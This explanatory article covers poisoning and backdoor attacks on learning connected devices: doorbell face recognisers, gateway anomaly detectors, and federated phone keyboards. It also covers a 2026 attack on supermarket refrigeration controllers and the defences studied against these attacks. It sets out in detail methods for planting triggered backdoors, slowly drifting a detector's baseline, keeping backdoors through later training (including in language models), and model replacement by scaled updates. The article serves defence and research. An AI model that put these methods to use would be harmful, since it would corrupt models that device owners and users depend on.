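# Connected devices that learn and update: attacks through training data, models and software updates

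## How connected devices learn and update, and who supplies what they receive

A connected device is a product with a computer and a network link, such as a camera, a car, a robot, a TV box or a thermostat. Many of these products keep changing after the sale because their makers send out new versions of the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. Many also contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. That behaviour changes when somebody supplies new examples or a new model. An over-the-air update can deliver software, settings or a model to millions of devices through the network.

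A device's supply chain consists of everyone whose data, code, models or parts end up in it, and an attacker could get in through any of them. A burglar can attack a single camera to get past it, but someone who can alter what the maker sends out reaches every camera of that type, because the cameras install anything the maker sends. Evidence about such attacks comes from incidents in the field and laboratory experiments.

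### A doorbell camera, from photographs to the front door

A doorbell camera that recognises faces shows how many parties are involved in such a device. This example is imaginary, but its parts are ordinary. When somebody comes to the door, one model, the detector, checks the picture for a person. If it finds one, a second model, the recogniser, checks whether the face belongs to somebody the household knows. The owner's phone then shows "Anna is at the door", "a stranger", or nothing.

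Both models are trained on photographs. Training the detector takes many thousands of street and doorstep scenes in which a worker has drawn a box around each person. Training the recogniser takes several pictures each of a great many people. A camera maker is unlikely to take all of these itself. It can buy a collection, download a public one or gather pictures from the web, and then pay a labelling firm to draw the boxes. So photographers, people who post pictures online, a data broker and a few hundred labellers supply the training data, and the maker may never meet any of them.

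The next step is to train the model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. The training software runs a labelled picture through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times. The recogniser learns to turn a face x into a shorter list of, say, 512 numbers, g(x). Training moves the lists for two pictures of the same person closer together and the lists for different people further apart. In use, the camera reports a match when the distance between g(visitor) and g(Anna's stored picture) falls below a threshold. The maker's engineers control training, but they rarely start from nothing. They often download a model that another company or a university has already trained and adjust it with the maker's own pictures, so whoever trained the first model also influences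 the second.

The engineers then put both models into the firmware. A build server, the computer that turns source code into a finished file, combines the maker's program with an operating system, drivers from the camera chip's maker, and dozens of free software libraries that volunteers maintain. For a cheap camera, a contract manufacturer may supply nearly the whole package while the brand adds a logo and a phone app.

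A release manager at the maker approves the finished file by signing it with a secret key, and uploads it to a server that the maker probably rents from a cloud company. Each camera periodically checks that server for a newer version. If there is one, the camera downloads the file, checks the signature, writes the new version into a spare part of its memory and restarts. The maker can also send new weights or settings without new firmware.

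The last step happens at the front door, where Anna stands before the camera while the owner types her name, and the camera stores the list of numbers for her face. Suppose the camera also stores a new list whenever it finds a close match, so that it still recognises her with new glasses or a haircut. The camera's behaviour then changes even though its weights stay as the maker left them. The owner only partly controls this step, because anybody who walks up to the door contributes to it. Some devices also retrain their weights as new data arrive (continual learning). Others compute a change to the weights at home and send it to the maker, who merges the changes from many homes into one shared model (federated learning).

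### What a hash and a signature prove

Delivery is the best protected of these steps, and its protection relies on a calculation called a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A camera that has the correct hash can therefore check a very large download by computing its hash and comparing 64 characters.

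If the correct hash is stored on the same server as the file, an intruder there can replace both. A digital signature lets the camera detect such a replacement, using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The maker keeps the secret key and puts the public key in every camera at the factory. To sign the firmware, the release manager's software computes its hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. The camera computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that hash against the signature. The check succeeds only if somebody with the secret key signed that exact hash. A thief who takes a camera apart and copies the public key can't forge a signature, because that key can only check signatures.

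A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If bad photographs have trained the detector to ignore certain visitors, the release manager signs the bad model in good faith and every camera correctly accepts it. The check also accepts old firmware that still has a security hole, because the maker once signed it, and anything that a thief signs with a stolen key. Update frameworks deal with part of this by adding rules on version numbers, expiry dates and separate keys for separate jobs.

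### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means supplying training data meant to make the resulting model behave wrongly. The crude version uses enough false labels to make the detector less accurate overall. The maker has a fair chance of noticing this, because engineers normally test a model on pictures they held back from training, and the score would drop.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The word covers any hidden behaviour or access that its maker can use, and in ordinary software it might be a secret password. In a model, a backdoor is a learned response that appears only with a trigger, which can be an object, a phrase, a sensor state or some other condition. Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for the right answer. A model with a backdoor then meets two conditions:

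f(x) = y

f(x with trigger) = y*

Here y* is the answer that the attacker has chosen.

For the doorbell, the trigger could be a red and white checked umbrella. The attacker adds a few hundred training pictures that show a person carrying such an umbrella but are labelled "nobody". Training reduces the total error over all the pictures, and linking the check pattern with "nobody" is an easy way to match the labels on those few hundred. Hardly any of the other pictures contain the pattern, so the link adds almost no error elsewhere. The finished detector still detects the postman and the neighbour but misses anyone carrying the umbrella, so the owner's phone gets no alert. The engineers' test will not catch this, because their held-back pictures contain no checked umbrellas.

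Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the detector misses the umbrella carrier on 88 visits out of 100, the rate is 88%. The rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary input, because a broken detector that never reports anybody would score 100%.

Poisoning is only one way to plant a backdoor. Somebody with access to the weights can train one in directly, without changing the maker's training photographs. A backdoor in the weights is also harder to find than a secret password in source code, because a reviewer may come across the password while reading the code, but no single part of the weights corresponds to the umbrella that triggers the backdoor.

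### Who can attack, and from where

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning systems that span devices and cloud servers, divides attackers into external and internal. External attackers tamper with traffic or feed malicious inputs to a finished model. Internal attackers include compromised devices, dishonest data owners and compromised gateways. For the doorbell, it helps to divide attackers further by the step each can reach.

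An outsider can influence what the device senses from the pavement in front of the house, without an account or password. Holding up a printed photograph of Anna might fool the camera once, but it would not change most cameras. This camera, however, stores new faces after a close match. A stranger who looks somewhat like Anna, wearing the right scarf in the right light, may get one picture stored as hers. That makes the next match easier, and over a few weeks the stored pictures can drift from Anna towards the stranger. The signature check does not run, because the camera receives no file.

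A participant in shared training contributes data or model changes that the maker has invited. The participant may be the person who uploads umbrella scenes to a public picture collection, or the owner of a camera that sends doctored changes to the shared model. One participant among a million may have little effect on the model, so an attacker has a reason to pose as many. Dang and colleagues describe "Sybil" clients, which are multiple identities that one party creates to bias the training. They also single out gateways that combine updates from several devices, because an attacker who controls a gateway can poison many contributions at once or substitute another model.

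An intruder can break into a supplier whose own staff are honest. What the intruder can do next depends on which of the supplier's machines they control. An intruder on the download server can replace the firmware file, but the cameras will reject the replacement because the signature no longer matches. If the intruder controls the build server, they can change the firmware before the release manager signs it, and the cameras will accept it.

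A malicious supplier doesn't need to break in, because the chip company, the contract manufacturer or the brand itself can put hidden access into the product. The brand can then sign the result with its own key. An honest company can also become malicious after the sale if a new owner or a government gives it different orders. A signature doesn't protect the device's owner from such a supplier, since it confirms only that the file came from that supplier.

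These roles can run together in practice. An intruder who takes over the labelling firm poisons data just as a dishonest labeller would.

### The refrigeration attack of October 2026

Many remote attacks on connected devices involve neither learning nor updates, including a large one on French supermarkets in autumn 2026. Commercial freezers have to warm up periodically to melt the ice inside them, and technicians set these defrost cycles remotely through a small networked computer, the controller. On the night of 11 to 12 October, intruders got into the controllers at about 700 supermarket sites and set the defrost to high temperatures. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report, records heavy losses of goods and at least 15 cases in which fires started. In one shop near Bordeaux, a defrost cycle reportedly ran for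 eight hours and raised the temperature to about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), a security company's analysis.

Accounts differ on how the intruders got in. DomainTools Investigations blames default passwords and default settings on controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, by another security company, Sekoia, describes the Danfoss controllers in the affected shops as unpatched, meaning they lacked available security fixes. The first news reports did not settle the question. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, noted that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned of three flaws in Danfoss controllers a year earlier, but could not say whether the intruders had used them. A later CISA warning, quoted in Climate Control News' *Refrigeration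 under cyber attack* (2026), covers both possibilities with the phrase "unpatched or internet-accessible".

Either way, the damage came from the controllers' own commands. DomainTools Investigations point out that an intruder with administrator access can change the operating settings without touching the firmware, using commands that look much like a technician's normal work. This involves neither training the controllers nor sending them an update in the supplier's name. The distinction between changing settings and sending an update is a fine one, because makers also deliver settings by over-the-air update, but it affects which defences work. If the intruders simply logged in, taking the control page off the internet would have saved the food, but even a perfect signature check on firmware would not have.

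Operators seem to have drawn that conclusion quickly. The government's alert of 12 October, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), told them to disconnect the controllers or filter access to them. Within days, the number of Danfoss controllers in France open to the internet had dropped by 71%, Poireault (2026) reported in *France*. The method still worked elsewhere, and a second wave on the night of 1 to 2 November reached around a dozen European countries. At three sites of the French blood service, intruders reprogrammed cold rooms to reach 110°C before staff intervened, according to Sekoia. Independent monitoring saved the medical products stored there, DomainTools Investigations reported.

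The attackers' identity is less clear than their method. The French government blames Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, citing evidence that includes traces of Farsi and servers the attackers also used to scout other industrial equipment. Martin (2026) notes in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that this attribution does not extend to the November wave and that Iran had not responded by the evening of the announcement. Two pro-Russian groups have claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks. DomainTools Investigations found no independent evidence for either account and considers the method so simple that almost anyone who found the controllers could have used it.

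### Why refusing updates is no answer

Although a supplier's update can carry an attack, blocking all updates would mostly make things worse. Known flaws with available patches, which are updates that repair them, are "by far the biggest risk" to connected devices, according to a study by the security company Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear that Geller (2026) covered in October in *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic*. The study draws on 5.4 billion security events and found an average of 24 connected devices per home (Bitdefender, 2026). Televisions, smart plugs and network storage boxes account for 67.1% of the vulnerability observations, according to *IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026).

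Old flaws stay useful to attackers for years. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment still appeared in blocked attack traffic. The two device types are routers and cameras. Publishing a patch also raises the risk for anyone who doesn't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw.

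The word "biggest" calls for caution because Bitdefender sells protection against what it counts, and a count of known flaws cannot include a backdoor that nobody has found. A malicious update with a valid signature would probably look like routine traffic in such data. So the study does not show that attacks through suppliers are rare or mild, but it does show that owners who refuse updates face a growing list of published flaws. After the November wave of attacks on refrigeration systems, European authorities also advised installing security updates promptly and fixing known flaws, as CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), a Swedish government notice, reports.

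Televisions and plugs can stay online for years after the maker stops issuing security updates (Pogorelec, 2026, *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch*), which leaves them in the same position as devices whose owners refuse every patch. Refusing updates also does not keep out a malicious supplier, since the same supplier wrote the firmware that came with the device.

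## A network gateway that learns what normal traffic looks like

A smart plug whose maker has stopped issuing patches can't protect itself, but another machine can watch its traffic. A security gateway does this where a home or factory network meets the internet. In many homes, it is the Wi-Fi router with extra software. Everything a device sends or receives passes through the gateway in small units called packets. The gateway can count the packets and record their size, order and destination, even when encryption hides their contents. If a plug normally reports to its maker's server once a minute and then starts contacting thousands of unfamiliar addresses, it is very probably infected with malware.

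A gateway that uses anomaly detection learns a model of each device's normal traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic departs from it. It can therefore detect new attacks that a list of known attacks would miss. But normal traffic changes, for example when a firmware update makes a camera send larger files or a factory adds a night shift. Engineers call this concept drift. The gateway keeps retraining on recent traffic because it would otherwise raise more and more false alarms. Its training data therefore comes from every device on the network, including any that an attacker controls.

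*DÏoT* (2018) describes a complete research system of this kind. One smart plug produces too little traffic to train a good model quickly, so the system combines training from many homes. Each home's gateway identifies the type of each new device and downloads the model for that type from a central service. The gateways then improve the model through federated learning, in which each gateway trains its own copy on local traffic and the service averages the copies.

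### How an attacker can raise the baseline slowly

A very simple detector is enough to show the weakness. Suppose the gateway keeps one number for a plug, m, which is its estimate of how many packets the plug normally sends in a minute. Each minute it counts the actual number, x. It raises an alarm if x is above 1.2m, and otherwise updates the estimate:

new m = 0.9m + 0.1x

Suppose the plug sends 100 packets a minute, so m is 100 and the alarm limit is 120. Malware that jumps to 1,000 packets a minute sets off the alarm at once. A patient attacker instead makes the plug send 119, which sets off no alarm. The new m is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 119 = 101.9, which raises the limit to about 122. If the attacker sends 1.19 × m every time, each step raises m by 1.9%, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.19 = 1.019. m doubles in 37 steps and passes ten times its starting value in 123, a little over two hours. The gateway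 then accepts 1,000 packets a minute as normal, although no reading ever crossed the limit.

Slower learning delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. If each new reading counts for 1% instead of 10%, doubling the estimate takes 366 steps, or about six hours, but the gateway also needs roughly ten times as long to adjust to a legitimate change in traffic. Readings from healthy devices limit the attack more effectively, so the attacker needs to control a large enough share of the readings. Suppose the gateway keeps a single estimate, m, for two identical plugs, reads them in turn, and only one has malware. The healthy plug's readings of 100 packets pull m back down after every push, and m settles between about 120 and 123 however long the attack continues.

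The same thing could happen in a greenhouse. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes a detector that retrains on a moving window of recent data, because plants grow and the heating changes with the seasons. An attacker could feed it small, slowly growing anomalies for some weeks, which would be hard to notice because a grower expects the readings to change. The attacker could then raise the humidity sharply without setting off an alarm.

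### The 2020 attack from behind an intact gateway

Real detectors model much more than a packet count, but a similar attack worked on DÏoT. Nguyen, Rieger and two colleagues described it in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2020. Three of the four had helped to design DÏoT. Earlier attacks on shared training usually required control of a participant, which here would be a gateway. Nguyen and colleagues assumed control only of ordinary devices behind some of the gateways, which an attacker could infect or buy and connect.

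The DÏoT model is a neural network that learns which sequences of packets are normal for a device type. To attack it, an infected device mixes a little malware traffic into its usual traffic, preferably when it is already busy. The current model filters the training data for the next one. If it raises no alarm, the gateway keeps the mixture, and the next model is a little less likely to flag that malware. This creates a backdoor whose trigger is the malware traffic itself, which the finished model classifies as normal.

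The attacker has to choose the ratio of malicious to normal traffic. If the ratio is too low, the model doesn't learn to accept the malware, but if it is too high, the gateway flags the traffic and drops it from training, or the central service detects an odd model.

To find how much malware traffic could go undetected, Nguyen and colleagues took 7,688 stretches of recorded traffic from five device types and added increasing amounts of malware traffic to each until the detector reacted. The malware ratio reached 36.7% on average, so an attacker could add a lot of malware traffic without being detected. The malware was Mirai, which recruits cameras and other devices to attack websites, and the recordings of it covered 13 activities, such as scanning for new victims and flooding a target. The normal traffic in the whole study came from 46 household devices.

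They then simulated 100 gateways that shared a model for a weather station. When the ratio was 35% and 20 of the gateways had infected stations behind them, the shared model accepted all of the malicious samples. It also still recognised all of the normal traffic, so testing it on clean data would not have revealed the attack. The model rejected some malicious samples only when 5% of the gateways or fewer had an infected device.

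Two defences at the central service failed. The first sorted the incoming models into two groups by their distance from each other and discarded the smaller group. With 25 poisoned models among 100, it caught the attack at a ratio of 30% but not at 20%, where the shared model accepted all the malware after three rounds of training. The second shrank unusually large changes and added random noise to the merged model. The attack still reached 100% after four rounds, and at the highest noise level the model recognised only 94.2% of normal traffic. A home gateway with that error rate would wrongly flag nearly six in every hundred normal samples, more than its owner would tolerate for long.

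The experiment used recorded traffic and assumed an attacker who knew the detector's design and settings. Because DÏoT trains a separate model for each device type, the attacker would have to infect devices in a fifth of the participating homes that own that type. That would be hard for a bestseller, but for a product in 500 participating homes, the attacker would need only 100. The experiment is almost seven years old, so its exact percentages are of little use for judging current products. The circular filter remains a problem for any detector that retrains on whatever it has failed to flag.

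### Limits that traffic cannot move

A fixed ceiling limits how far the attacker can raise m. Suppose the gateway in the earlier example also raises an alarm whenever the plug sends more than 250 packets in a minute, whatever the value of m. The attacker can still push m upwards, but after 40 steps the next reading of 1.19m would exceed 250. From then on, the attacker can send at most 250 packets a minute without raising an alarm, so m never rises above 250.

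The device's maker should know best what the device needs, so it makes sense for the maker to set the ceiling. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines a standard way for makers to declare these needs, known as RFC 8520 or MUD. When a device joins the network, it gives the address of a file on a server that the maker usually runs. Software on the local network downloads the file, checks its signature and turns its contents into rules for the router. In the specification's example, a light bulb needs to reach one online service and has no reason to contact the refrigerator or a printer, so the router can block everything except that service.

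Such a profile should stop much of the traffic that Nguyen and colleagues injected. A weather station that scans the internet for victims contacts addresses outside its profile, and if the gateway discards blocked packets, they never become training data. The profile may not stop the slow rise in the plug's traffic, because RFC 8520 covers whom a device may contact but not how much it may send. Malware can therefore send ever more packets to a permitted address.

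*Bandwidth Profiling Extensions for MUD* (Lear and Henry, 2019) proposed adding limits on traffic volume, in packets or bits per second. Its example is a coffee maker that never sends more than five small packets a minute, even when faulty. With that limit enforced, an attacker could barely raise the device's traffic. The proposal never became a standard, and the IETF's status page lists it as expired.

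Feraudo, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating IoT Botnet DDos Attacks through MUD and eBPF based Traffic Filtering*, built their own version, which enforces volume limits on the home router. To find sensible limits, they analysed recorded traffic from 81 devices. Smart-home hubs sent about 21 packets a minute over the main internet protocol, TCP, when active, but their peaks averaged 1,717. They tried one limit near each figure, 22 and 1,720. The lower limit would block a hub during legitimate bursts, while the higher one would let an attacker send far more than the hub's usual traffic. Starting from an estimate of 22, the slow attack in the example would reach 1,720 packets after about 223 steps, in under four hours. Limits are easier to choose for appliances, where the two were 40 and 250. Setting separate limits for each permitted destination, which they also allow for, would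 leave an attacker less room.

A declared profile protects against an infected device much better than against its maker. The maker writes the file, signs it and can replace it later. Lear and colleagues advise the local software to adopt changes promptly. A dishonest maker could declare a generous limit from the start, and Lear and Henry would rely on a human reviewer to notice this. Lear and colleagues let the network's administrator make the final decision, since the declarations are "not directives, but suggestions". But in most homes, nobody is likely to review them. The standard also doesn't suit phones and laptops, whose makers can't predict what the owner will do with them.

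### Why a model may keep a backdoor through later training

The simple estimate m recovers quickly after an attack. If the attacker stops after multiplying it by ten, about 43 minutes of normal traffic bring it back to within 10% of the true value. Neural networks often forget too much. A model trained only on new data can lose what it learned from the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A gateway must still recognise traffic from last year's cameras after learning this year's, so methods for continual learning try to preserve older knowledge, but they may also preserve a backdoor.

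One such method is replay, in which the gateway stores a small selection of old examples and mixes them into each new round of training, or trains a second model to generate imitations of them. A poisoned example that enters the store returns in every later round. Tim and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, warn of this on conceptual grounds, noting that gateways and similar machines often hold the stored examples. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents an intrusion detector that keeps learning from a computer's activity logs, also acknowledges that replaying malicious data that the system has wrongly classified as safe might weaken detection.

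Another method protects important weights. After training on the old data, the software estimates how much the error on those data would grow if each weight changed. Call this importance Fᵢ for weight number i. Training on new data then minimises

error on new data + c × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight's current value and c sets the strength of the protection. A weight with high importance becomes expensive to move, so training makes most of its changes elsewhere. If some of the old data carried a trigger, the weights that produce the backdoor also count as important. The formula contains nothing that would separate them from the weights that recognise an honest camera.

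Not every backdoor survives later training. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three older kinds of backdoor in image models, then trained the models on further tasks one after another. In a test with replay, the model stopped responding to the trigger in one example picture at the second, third or fourth of five tasks, depending on the attack. Later training had shifted its attention from the trigger in the corner to the dog in the middle.

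### Backdoors designed to survive updates

Guo and colleagues then designed two attacks to last. The blind attack hides in the training code. It adds the trigger to a few training examples as they pass through and changes the error that the training minimises to

L(f(x), y) + λ L(f(x with trigger), y*)

Here L measures how wrong an answer is, y is the right answer, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The weight λ makes up for the small number of triggered examples. A further condition limits how much the error on earlier tasks can rise, so training on each new task also preserves the backdoor from the previous ones. The attacker never needs to see the data.

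Guo and colleagues' latent attack interferes with the training for only one task. It puts the backdoor into important units because these change less as the network learns more tasks. Guo and colleagues compared the 200 units that mattered most for the first task with 200 random units after four more tasks. The important units had changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. When the researchers put the backdoor into random units instead, it began to fail at the second task.

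Guo and colleagues ran the latent attack on 36 combinations of learning method, network and picture collection. Its success rate was mostly around 90% and never below 82%. In a comparison under one weight-protecting method, the blind attack averaged 92% over five tasks and the latent attack 90%, against 73% to 75% for the three older attacks. The latent attack also worked with a real object. An orange ball in a photograph made the model answer "cat" in 82% or 86% of trials, depending on the learning method. After the researchers adjusted the attack to evade two existing defences, those defences reduced its success by about 2% at most.

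These rates are high, but the attacks require more access than an infected plug has, since the plug can only send bad data. The blind attack requires tampered training code, and the latent attack requires control of the training for one task. Someone who wrote a popular training library or published a ready-made model could have that control. Guo and colleagues also worked with small pictures, handwritten digits and newsgroup posts, so their percentages don't transfer directly to network traffic.

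*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has since narrowed the result. Guo and colleagues split learning into separate tasks, each with its own set of answers. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep joining one list and the model has to choose among all of them, as a gateway must when it tells apart a growing number of device types or attacks. The ICML paper reports that representative earlier attacks weakened substantially in this setting. It also finds that the most advanced earlier attack depends on the important units staying stable, which they do not when new classes keep arriving.

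The same paper also presents an attack that survives later training. The attacker trains a stand-in model on a series of substitute tasks, records how its weights change, and searches for one trigger that works at every stage. The attack anchors this trigger in the network's early layers, where the paper finds structures that stay the same through later training. The success rate was still high at the end of every test series. The paper calls this the first persistent and targeted backdoor for class-incremental learning, though *Attack On Prompt* (2024) had already pursued much the same aim for models that learn new classes through small add-ons called prompts. The attacker in *Attack On Prompt* only supplies the data for one class and can't change the labels or access the model, which is closer to what someone with a few infected devices could do.

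Language models show a similar pattern. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, report that over 99% of their backdoor's effect persisted through a series of later training tasks. They designed the poisoned examples to move the model's weights in the same direction as clean ones, so that later training was less likely to undo the backdoor.

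### A weak test on network traffic

There is less evidence from network traffic itself. In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, Salish and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a small detector to separate normal traffic from attacks while protecting important weights. They trained a second network to insert a trigger into 20% of the normal examples so that the detector's weights changed as they would on clean data. At test time, they added the trigger to attack traffic to try to make the detector classify it as normal.

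They measured the outcome with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches. The score on triggered traffic was about 0.7, which they count as a success for the attack. That is a noticeable loss, but the F1 score isn't an attack success rate, and 0.7 suggests that the detector still got much of the triggered traffic right.

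The figures for clean traffic are inconsistent. The detector scored 0.94 without poisoning, and with 20% poisoning it scored 0.93 in the table but 0.91 in the text. The difference is small, but the backdoor's stealth depends on this score. In the table, the clean score also rises with the amount of poison, from 0.87 at 5% to 0.93 at 20%. One would expect more poison to lower the score, or at least not raise it. Salish and Kuniyilh attribute the good clean score to the design of the trigger, but that doesn't explain why less poison would do more damage.

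The experiment used a single dataset from a network of 420 computers and 30 servers, so its results are weak evidence about plugs and cameras. Salish and Kuniyilh also assume that the attacker can follow the training error for every example, which a compromised sensor would not normally reveal. Most importantly for a paper on continual learning, they didn't measure whether the backdoor survives later updates, though they give a plausible explanation of why replay and weight protection should preserve it.

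### Cleaning the data and training against poison

A gateway can't easily remove a backdoor from a model, so it would help to catch bad data before the model learns from it. Data can be filtered by origin, but a trusted sensor can still send a false reading, so researchers also check the readings themselves. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose language models for this in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*. They changed the labels on motion readings from phones and watches, for example from walking to sitting, then asked the models whether each label fitted the readings and what the correct label was.

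After seeing three correct examples of each activity, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini all found and corrected every false label. Without examples, ChatGPT-3.5 made many mistakes and missed some cases of walking labelled as climbing stairs. However, Mithsara and colleagues tested only poisoned samples, so a program that always answered "poisoned" would also have detected 100% of them. The corrections are better evidence because the model had to name the actual activity. But the test didn't measure how often the method would wrongly change clean data, and nearly all the data in a home are clean. Sending every reading to an outside company's model also takes time and reduces privacy.

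The method looks for readings that don't match their labels. The traffic in the drift example has no labels, and each reading is only slightly higher than the last, so checking readings one at a time would probably miss the drift.

Adversarial training tries to make the model withstand bad data instead of removing it. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested it on five detectors that update with every new sample of device traffic. They poisoned the stream either by swapping labels or by adding noise to the readings. To defend the detectors, they used the same attack method to create extra samples for each batch, then trained on both the original batch and the extra samples.

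The defence's best result against swapped labels came when every label in the training data was wrong. One detector then scored an F1 of 0.904 with the defence and 0.049 without it. But the defence lowered the detector's score from 0.911 to 0.124 when there was no poisoning, and from 0.391 to 0.191 when 40% of the labels were swapped. A likely reason is that the defence swaps labels too. If there are only two labels, this corrects the wrong ones but also corrupts any correct ones it swaps. A gateway owner who doesn't know whether an attack is under way could not sensibly turn the defence on.

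Even the 0.904 is weaker than it looks, because the published scores are consistent with a test set in which about 94% of the samples belong to one class, and a program that always chose that class would score 0.914. The defence helped more against noise. When 40% of the samples contained noise, it raised another detector's score from 0.709 to 0.921. But when all of them did, that detector scored slightly higher without the defence (0.937) than with it (0.933).

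Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether software that detects concept drift would reveal the poisoning. In the noise test with the most alarms, only one of the 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. No alarms did when labels were swapped. Since 40% of the training samples in that noise test were poisoned, chance should have produced nine or ten matches, so the comparison may be faulty. The researchers advise against treating a drift alarm as proof of an attack. Some of their detectors raised 13 alarms on unpoisoned data.

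## Phone keyboards trained on their users' devices

Phone keyboards use federated learning on a much larger scale than home gateways do. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests the next word as a user types, using a model trained on the typing of millions of people. Private messages are useful training data because people write to friends differently from how they write web pages. Nobody has to label the messages, since the correct prediction is the word the user types next. But what people type also includes passwords and secrets that most would not want a company to collect.

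*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning, which trains models on users' devices without collecting their data. Google adopted it early for Gboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes the company's system and lists next-word prediction among its uses.

### How phones train a shared model

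Training runs in rounds. At the start of each one, the server picks a random group of phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, and sends them the current model, whose weights are w. Each phone trains the model to predict the words in its own stored text. After one or more passes, phone k has its own version, wₖ. It sends back the difference, Δₖ = wₖ − w, which is called an update, and the text stays on the phone. The server then averages the updates:

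new w = w + Σ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples on phone k, and n is the total for all phones in the round. A phone with 400 examples therefore counts twice as much as one with 200. The server then sends the new w to another random group of phones. After thousands of rounds, the company tests the model and releases it.

Averaging neural networks fails if they start from different random weights, as McMahan and colleagues showed with two models that recognise handwritten digits. When both models started from the same weights and then trained on different data, their average was better than either. All the phones in a round start from the same weights, w.

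### How one oversized update takes over

In a keyboard system of this kind, the phone does the training, so an attacker who controls the phone can put any numbers into the update. The infected device behind a gateway could only supply bad traffic, because the gateway did the training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this difference matters.

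"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" simulated a phone keyboard with public posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as one phone and having 100 of them train the model in each round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a chosen word after a trigger phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Some phrases promoted a brand, such as "Bing" after "search online using". The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's phone, because anyone who types the phrase triggers the backdoor.

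Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their method model replacement. The attacker takes the current model w and trains a copy, X, that predicts ordinary text well but also completes the trigger phrase as desired. If the attacker's phone simply sent X − w, the server would divide it by 100 and the honest updates would soon wash it out. So the phone multiplies the difference by 100 first:

new w = w + (1/100) × [100 (X − w) + the honest updates] ≈ X

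The approximation holds late in training, when the honest updates point in many different directions and nearly cancel, so the server replaces the shared model with the attacker's. The formula gives all phones equal weight, which at least stops an attacker from gaining influence by claiming to hold a huge amount of text, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for such attacks.

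One malicious phone in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, and the model still predicted ordinary text as accurately as before. The backdoor faded as other phones continued training the model. Even a weak backdoor, which suggested "Jeep" after the common phrase "like driving", lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors triggered by rare phrases lasted longer, because most of the model's weights belong to individual words and a phone changes a word's weights only if its user has typed that word.

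A real attacker can't choose when the server picks a particular phone. With eight malicious phones among the 83,293, or about 0.01%, the success rate still averaged 50% over 100 rounds. So few were enough because one appearance can plant the backdoor, and if the server draws 100 phones per round, there is about a 62% chance that it picks at least one of the eight within 100 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned the text and left the training alone needed at least 50 times as many phones as model replacement did for a similar result. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives it as 2.5% of phones, which would be about 2,080.

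### What a size limit changes

The attack depends on an update 100 times its natural size, so the obvious remedy is to limit the size. An update has a length, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared weight changes. Clipping shortens any update that is longer than a limit C and leaves the others as they are:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C / length of Δ)

Suppose 1,000 phones take part in a round with equal weight. Without a limit on update length, one phone can send an update of length 1,000 and move the average by 1, or an update of length 1,000,000 and move it by 1,000. If the server clips every update to a maximum length of 1, the same phone can move the average by at most 0.001.

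An attacker who controls 1% of all phones will have about ten in each round. If all ten push in the same direction, they can move the average by up to 0.01. An attacker with 10% of the phones will have about a hundred in each round and can move it by up to 0.1. Pushing the model a total distance of 1 would take 1,000 rounds with one phone per round, 100 rounds with ten and ten rounds with a hundred.

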